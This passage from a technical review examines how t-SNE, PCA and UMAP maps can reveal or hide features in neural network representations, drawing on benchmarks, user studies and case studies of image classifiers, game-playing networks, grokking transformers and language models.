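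The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by the pattern of distances between representations within each network, and t-SNE starts from the same distances. In the 2025 paper's examples, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two t-SNE maps could also look alike because the networks share an easy feature, even if everything else the networks compute is different.

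In an extreme case, representations could reveal nothing at all. *Representation biases* gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate result is correct but unreadable without the key. A system can therefore compute with a feature without representing it in a form that any ordinary plot would show. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and the paper does not suggest that trained networks work this way.

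### Evidence from larger networks

Variance can be even more uneven in larger networks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 65,705 activation vectors from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The first principal component explained 10% of the variance after the first layer but more than 90% in five of the middle layers. In versions of the model with random weights, it explained no more than about 5% in any of these layers, so training produced the imbalance. In the trained model, the component's share fell to 6% after the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations.

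*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, another language model, two of 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance at one point in the network. Keeping only the top eight dimensions in several layers preserved about 95% of the variance but ruined the model's predictions. On average, it became as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing evenly among 3,441 options. Keeping 256 dimensions preserved 99.9% of the variance, but the model's uncertainty was still equivalent to choosing among 145 options.

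These results confirm on a larger scale that directions with little variance can be essential. They do not show that easy features fill the top components in language models, because a few extreme activations may produce one dominant direction instead. Such outliers would also make PCA and t-SNE differ, because they affect a component plot more than a t-SNE map.

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) is closer to Lampinen and colleagues' question. It examined over 10,000 features in a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Complex features tended to emerge later in training than simple ones, and the network relied more on the simple ones. Lampinen and colleagues describe these findings as broadly compatible with their own. The agreement is encouraging, but the two papers are not fully independent because Lampinen and Hermann co-wrote both. In the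 ImageNet study, the researchers also did not choose the features in advance, so they had less control over how common or useful each one was.

A later experiment did control the features, in a setting closer to language. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts, such as a person's city of birth, written in two artificial languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

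The models that failed to transfer facts went through an early phase in which their representations grouped inputs by language more than by meaning. Blum and colleagues then varied how easy the language was to recognise. When the models read single characters instead of whole words, they had to combine several characters to identify the language, and they transferred facts between languages better. Writing one language in capitals and the other in lower case made the language easier to recognise, and transfer got worse. The language feature remained in the representations after the models had learned the facts and it was no longer useful.

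This supports the idea that an easily recognised feature can dominate a representation, and is also evidence that the dominance can harm what the network does. But it does not repeat the comparison of plots, because Blum and colleagues measured the angles between representations and did not draw t-SNE maps.

The direct evidence on t-SNE is thin. It consists of four maps, one for each number of easy features, from small networks with independent yes-or-no features. Lampinen and colleagues did not calculate silhouette scores for the maps or ask viewers to find the hard feature without labels. They judged by eye that t-SNE showed the hard feature more readily than the top principal components did, and that four easy features nearly hid it.

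They also expect that in a network with tens, hundreds or thousands of features, easier features would completely swamp some complex but important ones in any typical visualisation. They did not test this, and their maps include at most five features. The last row of the illustration shows how this could happen when all the easy features vary independently across the inputs. In real data, many features occur together or apply to only a few inputs, so a collection of photographs or sentences may contain far fewer distinct combinations of features than the number of features would allow.

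## Benchmarks and studies of how people read the maps

Lampinen and colleagues judged their four t-SNE maps by eye. Researchers in biology, statistics and visualisation have compared the same methods with numerical scores, and some have tested how well people find clusters in unlabelled plots. Little of their data came from neural networks, but they covered many more kinds of data.

### Scores for neighbours, distances and groups

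The most common score for local structure is the share of true neighbours that a map keeps. For each point, the analyst lists the k nearest neighbours in the original space and the k nearest in the map, and counts the points that appear in both lists:

Q(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ (number of shared neighbours of point i) / k

A map with random positions would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is close to zero for a large dataset.

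Trustworthiness and continuity are related scores that measure two kinds of error separately. Trustworthiness falls when a map places false neighbours next to a point, and falls further the lower those points ranked as neighbours in the original data. Continuity falls when a map moves true neighbours away from a point, and falls further the more points come between them. Both scores equal 1 when every neighbourhood is intact.

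The usual score for large-scale structure is the correlation between pairwise distances in the original space and in the map. If the points have labels, an analyst can also compute the silhouette score in the map.

These scores can differ widely for the same map. Suppose six points lie on a line in three pairs: A at 0 and 1, B at 10 and 11, and C at 100 and 101. If a map swaps the positions of B and C, every point is still next to its partner, so the map keeps 100% of nearest neighbours and the silhouette score stays at 0.93. But A and B, which were close, are now far apart, and the correlation between the original distances and those in the map is −0.09.

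The two rows of 13 points from the first section show the opposite case. The first principal component merges the rows and keeps none of the nearest neighbours, yet the correlation of distances is 0.99 because most distances in the data run along the rows. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* (2022), a review of methods for bacterial data, warns more generally that a map can lose fine structure despite a high correlation, or get large distances wrong despite a high neighbour score.

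### A benchmark on text, cells and genomes

De Bodt and colleagues scored six methods on four datasets, mostly with default settings. One dataset, the Simple English Wikipedia paragraphs described earlier, consists of vectors from a language model. The others are 23,822 cells from the mouse brain, 20,272 cells from brain organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in the laboratory) and 3,450 human genomes. The table gives the share of the ten nearest neighbours that each plot kept and the correlation of distances.

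| Dataset | Neighbours kept, PCA | Neighbours kept, t-SNE | Neighbours kept, UMAP | Distances, PCA | Distances, t-SNE | Distances, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mouse brain cells | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Organoid cells | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Human genomes | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

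t-SNE kept the most neighbours on every dataset, and PCA kept almost none. On the three biological datasets PCA was clearly better at distances. On the language model's vectors, the only neural network representations in the benchmark, that advantage almost disappeared. The small share of variance in the first two components (6.6%) does not explain this by itself, because the first two components of the genome data explained even less, 5.8%, and still gave a correlation of 0.83.

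A score of 0.26 on the Wikipedia paragraphs is more than 12,000 times what a random map would get. It also means about three quarters of a paragraph's ten nearest neighbours in the model's representation are not among the ten closest dots in the map. The dots that appear in their place may well represent paragraphs on the same topic, so the clusters can still be informative, but two adjacent dots don't necessarily represent nearest neighbours in the model.

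Ten neighbours is an arbitrary choice, so de Bodt and colleagues also combined the results for all neighbourhood sizes. They first corrected each one for chance,

R(k) = ((n − 1) Q(k) − k) / (n − 1 − k),

so that 0 is the level of a random map and 1 is perfect. They then averaged R(k) over all k, giving each k a weight of 1/k so that small neighbourhoods counted most. t-SNE came first again on all four datasets. On the Wikipedia paragraphs it scored 0.21, compared with 0.13 for UMAP and 0.06 for PCA.

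Whether PCA preserves distances better than t-SNE depends on the measure. De Bodt and colleagues also divided each pair's distance in the map by its original distance and measured how much this ratio varied. By this measure, t-SNE distorted distances less than PCA on all four datasets. On the mouse cells, the variation was 0.19 for t-SNE and 0.34 for PCA, although PCA's correlation was twice as high. This is probably because PCA puts many pairs of points almost on top of each other when they differ only in directions the plot leaves out, which makes their ratios close to zero.

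De Bodt and colleagues had already reduced the two cell datasets to 50 principal components, which kept about 60% of the variance, and they computed the scores against the reduced data. This further limits the scores for these datasets, because they don't reflect any information that PCA had removed.

The plots also differed in ways that the scores do not measure. The organoid cells came from successive stages of development, but t-SNE showed them as separate clusters rather than a continuous progression. In the genome maps, a person whose parents came from different continents could appear inside one parent's cluster rather than between the two. PCA placed people of mixed ancestry between the groups, as expected, but some groups overlapped on the first two components and separated only on the third.

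From this experience, de Bodt and colleagues derive 20 recommendations. Several apply directly to someone studying a network:

- Look at more than one method and more than one perplexity, and plot later pairs of principal components as well as the first.
- Colour the points by everything known about the inputs, including facts that should not matter, such as where a sample came from.
- Do not run clustering, regression or classification on the two-dimensional positions. Use the original vectors.
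- Leave out axis labels and tick marks on t-SNE maps, since they suggest that a reader can measure distances.
- Report the software version, the settings, the range of settings tried and a quality measure, such as the share of neighbours kept.

### The elephant dispute

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to look for cell types, and a dispute among them centred on which score to use. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data so much that the maps are counter-productive for exploration. They recommend plots and analyses designed around a specific hypothesis.

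*The specious art of single-cell genomics* introduces Picasso, a program that trains a neural network to arrange cells in any outline the user chooses, such as an elephant or a flower, while preserving the distances between cells as well as it can. The paper compares these pictures with t-SNE, UMAP and PCA on three datasets, measuring how well each preserves the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephants and flowers did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP.

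Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that these measures were inadequate. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve the original distances. But they also measured whether each cell kept its neighbours and whether cells of the same class stayed together, and on these measures the maps did contain biologically relevant information. (Kobak also co-wrote de Bodt and colleagues' review, so the two are not independent.)

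The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. An elephant-shaped map that preserves distances as well as t-SNE does is good evidence against reading distances from a t-SNE map. It is weaker evidence that the t-SNE map is arbitrary. Picasso was trained to preserve distances, so the elephant's outline is arbitrary but the positions of the cells inside it are not. Also, t-SNE was not designed to preserve distances between distant groups. The objection holds against an analyst who concludes from a map that a network represents French as closer to Spanish than to German, but it has much less force against one who notices an unexpected cluster and then checks it in the original activations.

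Scoring maps by how well they preserve nearest neighbours favours t-SNE, which is built to preserve them. *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention* (Herring and Lister, 2025) challenges the use of neighbours to measure how much structure a map retains.

### How well people find clusters

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, tested how well people can read such maps. The 60 participants, mostly graduate students in computer science, saw eight datasets plotted with 12 methods. The datasets had 151 to 1,083 points and three to eight labelled classes, and included data on olive oils, skin diseases, faces and handwritten digits. All the dots were grey unless a task required a highlighted point or group, so participants could not use colour to tell the classes apart.

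Each participant completed four tasks, drawing a loop around the dots they chose:

1. Find all the well-separated clusters.
2. Find the cluster that contains a highlighted point, which lay near the edge of its class.
3. Find the cluster nearest to a highlighted one.
4. Find the densest cluster.

Xia and colleagues compared the answers with the class labels and, for the last two tasks, with distances and densities in the original data. Precision is the share of selected dots that belonged to the right class, and recall is the share of that class's dots that the participant selected.

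In the first task, precision was 89% with UMAP and 85% with t-SNE, and recall was almost the same. The average over all 12 methods was 69%. UMAP and t-SNE were both significantly better than every other method, including PCA. In the second task, they again had the highest precision, at 86% and 85% respectively, compared with an average of 67%.

People did much worse on distance and density with every method. Average precision was 32% for finding the nearest cluster and 29% for finding the densest. PCA came third in precision on both tasks, with 39% and 34%, and second in recall. UMAP had the highest precision for distance, 44%, but the eighth-highest recall. People looking at two principal components still often chose the wrong cluster as the nearest, although PCA's axes and distances may be easier to interpret in principle.

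The study also helps separate the effects of locality and nonlinearity. Xia and colleagues included t-SNLE, which looks for the linear projection that best meets t-SNE's goal of keeping neighbours together. People found clusters significantly better with t-SNLE than with PCA, though not as well as with t-SNE. MDS and Isomap, the nonlinear methods that try to preserve all distances, were not significantly better than PCA. Focusing on neighbours therefore helped people find clusters even when the projection was linear, while nonlinearity without that focus did not clearly help. In the second task, however, Isomap beat PCA and t-SNLE did not. Locally linear embedding, which is both local and nonlinear, did poorly at finding clusters, so the two properties do not guarantee a good result.

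Two features of the design probably favoured t-SNE. Xia and colleagues picked datasets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one of the plots. They also asked 20 other students to choose the best of five perplexities for each dataset, after telling them how many classes there were and how large each one was. The chosen values ranged from 5 to 40. An analyst exploring an unfamiliar layer has no such information to guide the choice of perplexity, and PCA has no setting to tune. The results therefore show what people can see in a well-tuned t-SNE map of data that contain clusters, but not how often people see clusters that aren't there.

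Participants also ranked the 12 plots of each dataset by how well they separated clusters, with 12 points for first place and 1 for last. UMAP averaged 9.3, t-SNE 8.6 and PCA 5.9. These scores correlated fairly well (0.73) with accuracy in the first task, but participants might also have liked a plot that split one class into two neat clusters. De Bodt and colleagues cite other studies that give reason for caution about such preferences. In one, people preferred eye-catching maps, and how eye-catching a map was depended partly on how well it separated the classes. In another, novices preferred gradual structure, while experts adapted their preference to the dataset.

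### How scientists use the plots

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers outside computer science use these methods. They counted citations in 21,249 papers and found that t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the three most cited methods. They then read 71 papers closely: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics.

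PCA was by far the most common method in the 71 papers reviewed. Researchers compared several clusters in 46 of the papers, and gave a meaning to the axes or to regions of the plot in 34. They most often used the plots to confirm something they already suspected. In one example, researchers measured honeys with an electronic sensor, plotted the principal components, and took the separation of the clusters as evidence that the sensor could identify which flowers the honey came from.

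Cashman and colleagues describe several kinds of misuse as common:

- Researchers used PCA to identify clusters, although Xia and colleagues had found other methods better for this.
- They treated the distances between clusters as real in plots that do not preserve them, including t-SNE maps.
- They labelled the axes "TSNE1" and "TSNE2", added grid lines, or divided a plot into quadrants and treated each quadrant as a group.
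- They ran statistical tests on the reduced data as if these were new measurements.
- They did not report settings such as the perplexity, so a reader could not tell whether they had picked the most convenient picture.

A gap in a PCA plot is always a gap in the data, which qualifies the criticism of PCA. Readers can still go wrong by concluding that two groups are the same because they overlap in the plot. In one of the surveyed papers, PCA could not clearly separate three species of turmeric, but a method that used the species labels could, so the measurements contained information that the first components did not show.

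The risks are partly reversed for t-SNE, since the map may show a wide gap where the gap in the original data is small. In both cases, Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the dimensions as a better way to confirm that known groups are separate in the data. A linear probe does this for a network's activations.

The survey excluded computer science, so it does not measure how often researchers misread maps of neural networks. It also covered only papers that had more than five citations and were easy to obtain. Its examples are still useful warnings, because studies of neural networks use the same plots for the same purposes.

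### Why expected clusters do not appear

If an analyst colours a t-SNE map by a known feature and the colours are mixed, the network may not separate the feature's values, the perplexity may be wrong, or the program may have settled on a bad layout. The usual scores do not distinguish these causes. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* proposes a test that partly distinguishes them by examining the affinities before t-SNE computes the layout.

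It computes two numbers for each point, also called precision and recall but defined differently from those in the user study. Precision is the share of a point's total affinity that goes to points with the same label. Recall is the share of the other points with that label that the point is linked to. For example, suppose a point has affinities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to its three neighbours, and only the first two share its label. Its precision is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If 20 other points have that label, its recall is 2/20 = 0.1.

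Raising the perplexity adds links, which usually increases recall and lowers precision. An analyst can compute both for a range of perplexities and choose a compromise without making any maps. If precision is low at every setting, neighbours in the original space do not share the label, and rearranging the dots will not fix that. If precision is high but the map still mixes the labels, the layout is the problem, and a different initialization or more optimization steps may help.

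In the previous section's example with unequal gaps, the average precision for the hard feature is the share of affinity that went to points with the same value of that feature. It fell almost to chance as the number of easy features grew, although one principal component still showed the hard feature clearly. A feature with low precision is therefore unlikely to show up in a t-SNE map, but the network may still represent it.

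Recall is harder to interpret. At a perplexity of 30, average recall for the MNIST digits is below about 3%, yet t-SNE separates them well. Low recall is a reason to check whether a class has split into pieces, but it does not predict a split.

Both numbers require labels, so analysts can use them to explain why a map fails to show a feature they already have in mind, but not to discover one that nobody has thought of.

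### From average scores to one network

Benchmark results are averages over points, people and datasets, but an analyst is usually studying one network. Across the eight datasets in Xia and colleagues' study, precision in finding clusters varied much less with t-SNE (normalised standard deviation 0.05) than with PCA (0.23). This suggests that PCA works well on some datasets and badly on others, so its average is little help in predicting how well it will work on a new one. The steadier result for t-SNE is encouraging, but it comes from small datasets chosen because their classes could be separated.

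An average over points can also hide a local failure. If a map of 10,000 inputs scrambles the neighbourhoods of a group of 100, the average share of neighbours kept falls by at most one percentage point, even if the analyst cares about that group in particular. De Bodt and colleagues therefore recommend software that colours each point by the quality of the map around it. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) presents a package for inspecting distortions within a single map in this way.

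The scores also have no set threshold for a good map. Nobody usually knows the best score that any flat map of a given dataset could reach, so 0.26 may be close to the limit or far below it. An analyst can use the scores to choose between two maps of the same layer, but the scores don't directly show whether a particular cluster in the chosen map exists in the network.

*DRtool* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) offers a way to test whether two groups in a map are also separate in the original space. The analyst marks the two groups, and the program builds the minimum spanning tree in the original space, which is the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. It then counts how many paths in the tree cross from one group to the other. There should be many crossings if the groups are parts of one cluster and few if there is a gap between them.

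Lin and Fukuyama compare the number of links crossing the boundary between two groups with the number that a single cluster could produce. For this comparison they use the kind of single-peaked cluster that would have the fewest crossings, so the test seldom declares a split by mistake. However, the analyst still chooses the groups after seeing the map, and t-SNE tends to open gaps where the data happen to have few links. It is safer to mark the groups on one set of inputs, train a simple classifier to recognise them from the activations, and run the test on inputs that were not in the map.

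## Case studies: maps of trained vision, game-playing and language models

Three early case studies used t-SNE to examine an image classifier, a game-playing network and a network that combines permutations. None of them compared the map with a linear plot, so they show what t-SNE can reveal about a trained network but not whether PCA would have missed it. More recent studies of language models have used several methods, and some of the clearest structures they found appeared in linear plots.

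### Hidden layers of an image classifier

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues mapped the layers of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. For each dataset, they trained one network with four fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units and one convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Each map showed 2,000 images, usually ones the network had not seen in training.

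They scored the maps by neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the map that belong to the same class as the point, averaged over all points. A map that placed points from ten equally common classes at random would score about 10%.

| Images | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89% |
| MNIST | Fully connected network, last hidden layer, before training | 84% |
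| MNIST | Same layer, after training | 98% |
| SVHN | Fully connected network, last hidden layer, before training | 21% |
| SVHN | First hidden layer, after training | 53% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, after training | 67% |
| SVHN | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 53% |

The untrained network already separated the MNIST digits well. Even with random weights, it produced similar activations for images with similar pixels, so the map showed clusters that were already present in the input. Clusters in a map of a trained layer are therefore evidence of learning only if they are clearer than in maps of the raw input and of the same layer before training. The SVHN clusters were clearer after training than in either of those maps.

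A network may still tell the classes apart when its map has a low neighbourhood hit. The convolutional network classified 79% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, although the neighbourhood hit was only 53%. Rauber and colleagues call this evidence asymmetric because a map that clearly separates the classes shows that they are easy to classify, but a map that mixes them does not show that they are hard.

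Their most informative map was of SVHN. Each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. To test whether this difference caused the split, they converted the images to outlines, which look much the same for both kinds of digit, and retrained the networks. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points in the fully connected network and by 0.65 points in the convolutional one.

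The result is good evidence that brightness caused the split. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence that brightness had been limiting the networks' performance, because outlines also remove colour and shading. The case also does not show that t-SNE has an advantage over PCA, whose first components might have shown the same split. Whether a digit is lighter than its background affects many pixels at once, and simple features often account for much of the variance, as they did in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks.

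In these maps, images that lay among points of another class were often ones that the network misclassified, such as a 3 that resembled a 5. In one sample of training images, the convolutional network made only two errors, and one of those images was mislabeled. But Rauber and colleagues warn that such outliers may appear when t-SNE starts from one layout and not from another.

Differences within a class can fade from layer to layer. Hoyt and Owen mapped a ResNet that classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Up to layer 49, the bags formed two widely separated clusters, one of purses with handles well above the body and the other of clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and merged by the last layers. Training did not reward the network for telling the two kinds of bag apart. The map cannot show whether the distinction disappeared or only came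 to account for a smaller share of the variance.

Comparing t-SNE maps of different layers requires similar starting layouts. Hoyt and Owen used the same random seed for every layer. Rauber and colleagues mapped the first layer and started all the other maps from that map. They had also tried starting each map from the previous layer's map, but each one then began closer to a good solution, and the clusters seemed to improve for that reason alone.

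For plots of a layer's units, in which strongly correlated units appear close together, they used MDS instead of t-SNE because it gave more coherent pictures. In the MNIST network, the units that best distinguished the digit 8 were scattered across the plot before training and close together afterwards.

### Game screens in a network's last layer

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained a network to play Atari video games from screen pixels. They recorded the representations in its last hidden layer during two hours of *Space Invaders*, mapped them with t-SNE and coloured each point by the future reward the network predicted.

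Some neighbouring points came from screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards. Near the end of a level, for example, the player's shelters no longer matter much, and screens with and without them were close together on the map. The network predicted high rewards both for screens full of enemies and for almost empty ones, because clearing a screen brings a new wave. Mnih and colleagues took the map as a sign that the network had learned what matters for play and not only what the screen looks like. When they added screens from half an hour of human play, those points were arranged similarly.

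A linear plot could have shown part of this, because the network computes the expected reward of each move as a weighted sum of the activations in this layer. An axis with the same weights would order the screens exactly by that reward. The t-SNE map also placed full and nearly empty screens in different regions despite their similar expected rewards, a difference this axis would hide. Other researchers later coloured such maps by hand-crafted features of the games and concluded that the networks group game states into a hierarchy. Their labels, like the example screens from *Space Invaders*, depended on what the researchers chose to look at.

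### Permutations that group by subgroup

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of mathematical operations, such as addition modulo 97. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn its properties from the table. They often memorised the training entries long before they could fill in the others. The paper's title, *Grokking*, refers to this delay.

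Power and colleagues used t-SNE to map weights instead of representations of inputs. Each dot was the output layer's weight vector for one possible answer. One network had learned to combine permutations of five items, of which there are 120. Its map had distinct clusters, each a coset of a particular subgroup or of a closely related one.

A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two members gives another member. This one has ten members and the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a pentagon. Combining each of the ten with the same further permutation gives another set of ten, called a coset. The cosets of one such subgroup divide the 120 permutations into 12 sets. Nobody had given the network any information about subgroups.

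In a second map, from a network trained on modular addition, lines joining each number to the one 8 greater formed a circle. Power and colleagues saw such clear structure only in some networks, more often in those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained how networks can solve such tasks by examining the weights directly. For addition modulo n, earlier work had found that a network turns each number a into the angle 2πka/n, for a few whole-number frequencies k, and stores the cosine and sine. It then scores each candidate answer c for the sum a + b by

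cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

which is largest when c is correct. This accounts for the circle. It may also account for the steps of 8. At a frequency of 12, adding 8 turns the angle through 96/97 of a full circle, so each number lands right beside the number 8 larger. Power and colleagues do not report which frequencies their network used.

For permutations, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks use matrices instead of angles. Their main network, which had one hidden layer, encoded each permutation as a 4-by-4 matrix and a number for whether the permutation is even or odd. It multiplied the matrices for the two inputs and compared the product with the matrix for each possible answer. These two encodings explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and discarding the rest reduced the error on unseen examples by 70%. The output weights could have varied in 120 dimensions but used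 only 17, one for each of the matrix's 16 entries and one for even or odd.

This account does not by itself predict the clusters in the 2022 map. In the 4-by-4 encoding, the squared distance between two permutations is 10 − 2f, where f is the number of items that both send to the same place. Two permutations that differ by one swap agree on three items, so their squared distance is 4. Two members of the same ten-element coset agree on at most one item, so their squared distance is at least 8. Adding the even-or-odd number does not make members of a coset nearest neighbours, because each permutation agrees on two items with some permutations outside its coset that share its even-or-odd number, and these are closer. If all the entries carry equal weight, t-SNE should therefore not group this network's permutations into the cosets that appeared in 2022.

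However, Chughtai and colleagues also found that networks trained on the same task learn different families of matrices, depending on the random start and the settings. The network in the 2022 map probably used a different family. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) dispute the matrix account. They analysed networks trained on permutations of five and six items and concluded that these networks break the calculation down by subgroups and their cosets. If they are right, the clusters were direct evidence of the method. Under either account, the map correctly suggested that the network had learned mathematical structure, but researchers had to study the weights and remove parts of the network to find out how it calculates.

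### The same questions in five languages

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, plotted the same representations with t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. They used GPT-4 to translate English logic and mathematics questions into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and gave all the versions to Llama-3-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2-7B (28 layers). At each layer, they recorded the vector at the last position of each question.

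The vectors formed clusters by language in the layers near the input and the output, but the languages mixed in the middle layers. Shao and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across methods, so t-SNE had no evident advantage here over the first two components. They report no scores for the plots, so one method may still have separated the languages more sharply.

Measurements on the original vectors support this interpretation. For Llama-3-8B on one set of logic questions, the average cosine similarity between the English and Chinese versions of a question rose from 0.58 in the first layer to 0.85 in the thirteenth, then fell to 0.36 in the last. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The similarity between different questions in the same language first fell and then rose.

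The mixing on the map shows only that language no longer determines which points are neighbours. The middle layers may still encode the language. A cosine similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for a direction that separates English from Chinese.

Shao and colleagues propose that the first layers turn text into concepts, the middle layers reason with them and the last layers turn the result back into text. Their tests give mixed support. When they stored the weights of one group of layers at a time at lower precision, Qwen2-7B's accuracy on the logic questions fell most for the middle group. But that group had 23 layers, and the other two had three and two. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B one group at a time. Training only the first two layers gave 74% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 68% for training only the 20 layers they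 considered most active in reasoning.

### Long vectors and large activations

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, studied GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B with PCA and UMAP. They call their GPT-2 model Large but count 12 blocks, the number in the smallest version. They chose UMAP over t-SNE because they thought it better preserved global relationships, although Kobak and Linderman's experiments suggest that how well these are preserved depends largely on the starting layout.

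Each block of a transformer has an attention component, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total that passes from block to block. Ning and colleagues plotted the outputs before this addition. In the middle blocks of both models, attention and MLP outputs occupied different regions of the PCA and UMAP plots.

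For the PCA plots, Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors over many texts, which removes much of the spread and makes the gap look cleaner than it is for single vectors. The UMAP plots are better evidence for the gap because they show 500,000 individual vectors. The gap also appeared in every repeated run. But in some runs on LLaMa, a few distant outliers squeezed all the other points into a small area. Ning and colleagues traced some of the outliers in one run to a single full stop in a recipe and to 137 symbols, nearly all vertical bars, in another text. The vectors for the full stop and one of the bars had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, yet UMAP put them in almost the same place.

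The first position in a text causes a different problem, because in the middle layers of both models its vector is far longer than the others. LLaMa always receives a special start symbol there, but Ning and colleagues found that almost any other symbol also produces a long vector if it comes first.

A few such vectors can determine the first component of a PCA plot. Suppose the ordinary vectors have a total variance of 100, and one vector in 1,000 lies 1,000 units away from them, always in the same direction. These long vectors add about 1,000²/1,000 = 1,000 to the variance, which is 91% of the new total. The first component then points towards the long vectors, and the ordinary vectors are bunched together at the other end of the axis.

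t-SNE is less sensitive to long vectors, as it was to the outliers in Bergam and colleagues' tests. But if the program starts from a PCA plot, one of the two starting axes does little more than separate the long vectors from the rest. Ning and colleagues left out the first position in many plots and scaled the vectors to unit length in others. They also needed this scaling to plot all layers together, since vectors grow longer through the network and the later layers would otherwise have dominated.

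Large activations in a few units, such as the two that dominated the variance in GPT-2, affect t-SNE more directly. Euclidean distance squares the difference in each unit, so one large difference can outweigh many small ones. Suppose a sentence has two candidates for its nearest neighbour:

| Candidate | Difference in each of 100 ordinary units | Difference in one large unit | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
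| Same topic | 1 | 30 | 100 + 900 = 1,000 |
| Different topic | 2 | 5 | 400 + 25 = 425 |

The sentence on the same topic would be closer without the large unit, at 100 against 400, but the large unit makes the unrelated sentence closer, so t-SNE would give the unrelated pair the larger affinity. In a big dataset, some other sentences on the same topic will happen to have similar values in the large unit, so the topic may still appear in the map, but as a long streak or several pieces.

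Scaling vectors to unit length does not solve this problem, because a unit whose large values vary between inputs also dominates the vector's direction. If the unit has the same large value for every input, it adds nothing to Euclidean distances but raises every cosine similarity. With a constant value of 100 in one unit and independent values with a standard deviation of 1 in 767 others, two unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity of about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93. A high similarity between translations is therefore informative only when compared with the similarity between unrelated questions at the same layer, and Shao and colleagues made that comparison.

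### Linear views that stay fixed

t-SNE is awkward for following a network through training, because each new map rearranges all the points. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) demonstrates this with an MNIST classifier recorded over 99 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network learned most digits early but recognised the digit 1 only from epoch 14 and the digit 7 only from epoch 21. In t-SNE and UMAP maps of its ten output probabilities, these jumps were hard to spot because all the other digits moved too. The maps still differed considerably from one epoch to the next after epoch 30, when the network had begun to settle.

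The axes of a linear projection can stay fixed while the network changes, so a point moves only if its own vector changes. In such a projection, the two digits the network learned late visibly moved into place at epochs 14 and 21. Training and test images can also be plotted on the same axes. For a CIFAR-10 network, most training images settled near the correct class while test images kept moving back and forth, a sign that the network had overfitted.

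Positions between two groups also have a definite meaning in a linear plot. An image with a probability of 0.5 for "sandal" and 0.5 for "sneaker" lies exactly halfway between the points for a sandal and a sneaker that are each classified with probability 1. In one projection of a Fashion-MNIST classifier, the images of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay mostly along the edges of a triangle, so uncertain classifications were usually between two classes rather than all three. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, which indicates confusion among all three classes. t-SNE drew the three kinds of footwear as separate clusters and hid the uncertain cases, possibly because its settings were poorly chosen.

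This comparison is unusually favorable to linear methods. The output layer has only ten dimensions, each with a known meaning, and the researchers picked the most revealing projections after they knew which classes to examine. The first two principal components would not have been enough. The ten classes vary about equally, so those two components were hardly better than the third, much as the calculation for equidistant clusters predicts.

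The Grand Tour avoids choosing axes by slowly rotating the data and showing one projection after another. This works less well for a hidden layer. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically preserves only about 1/√512, or 4%, of the distance between two groups, while each group may be as spread out along it as along any other direction. A viewer could watch for a long time without seeing the groups separate.

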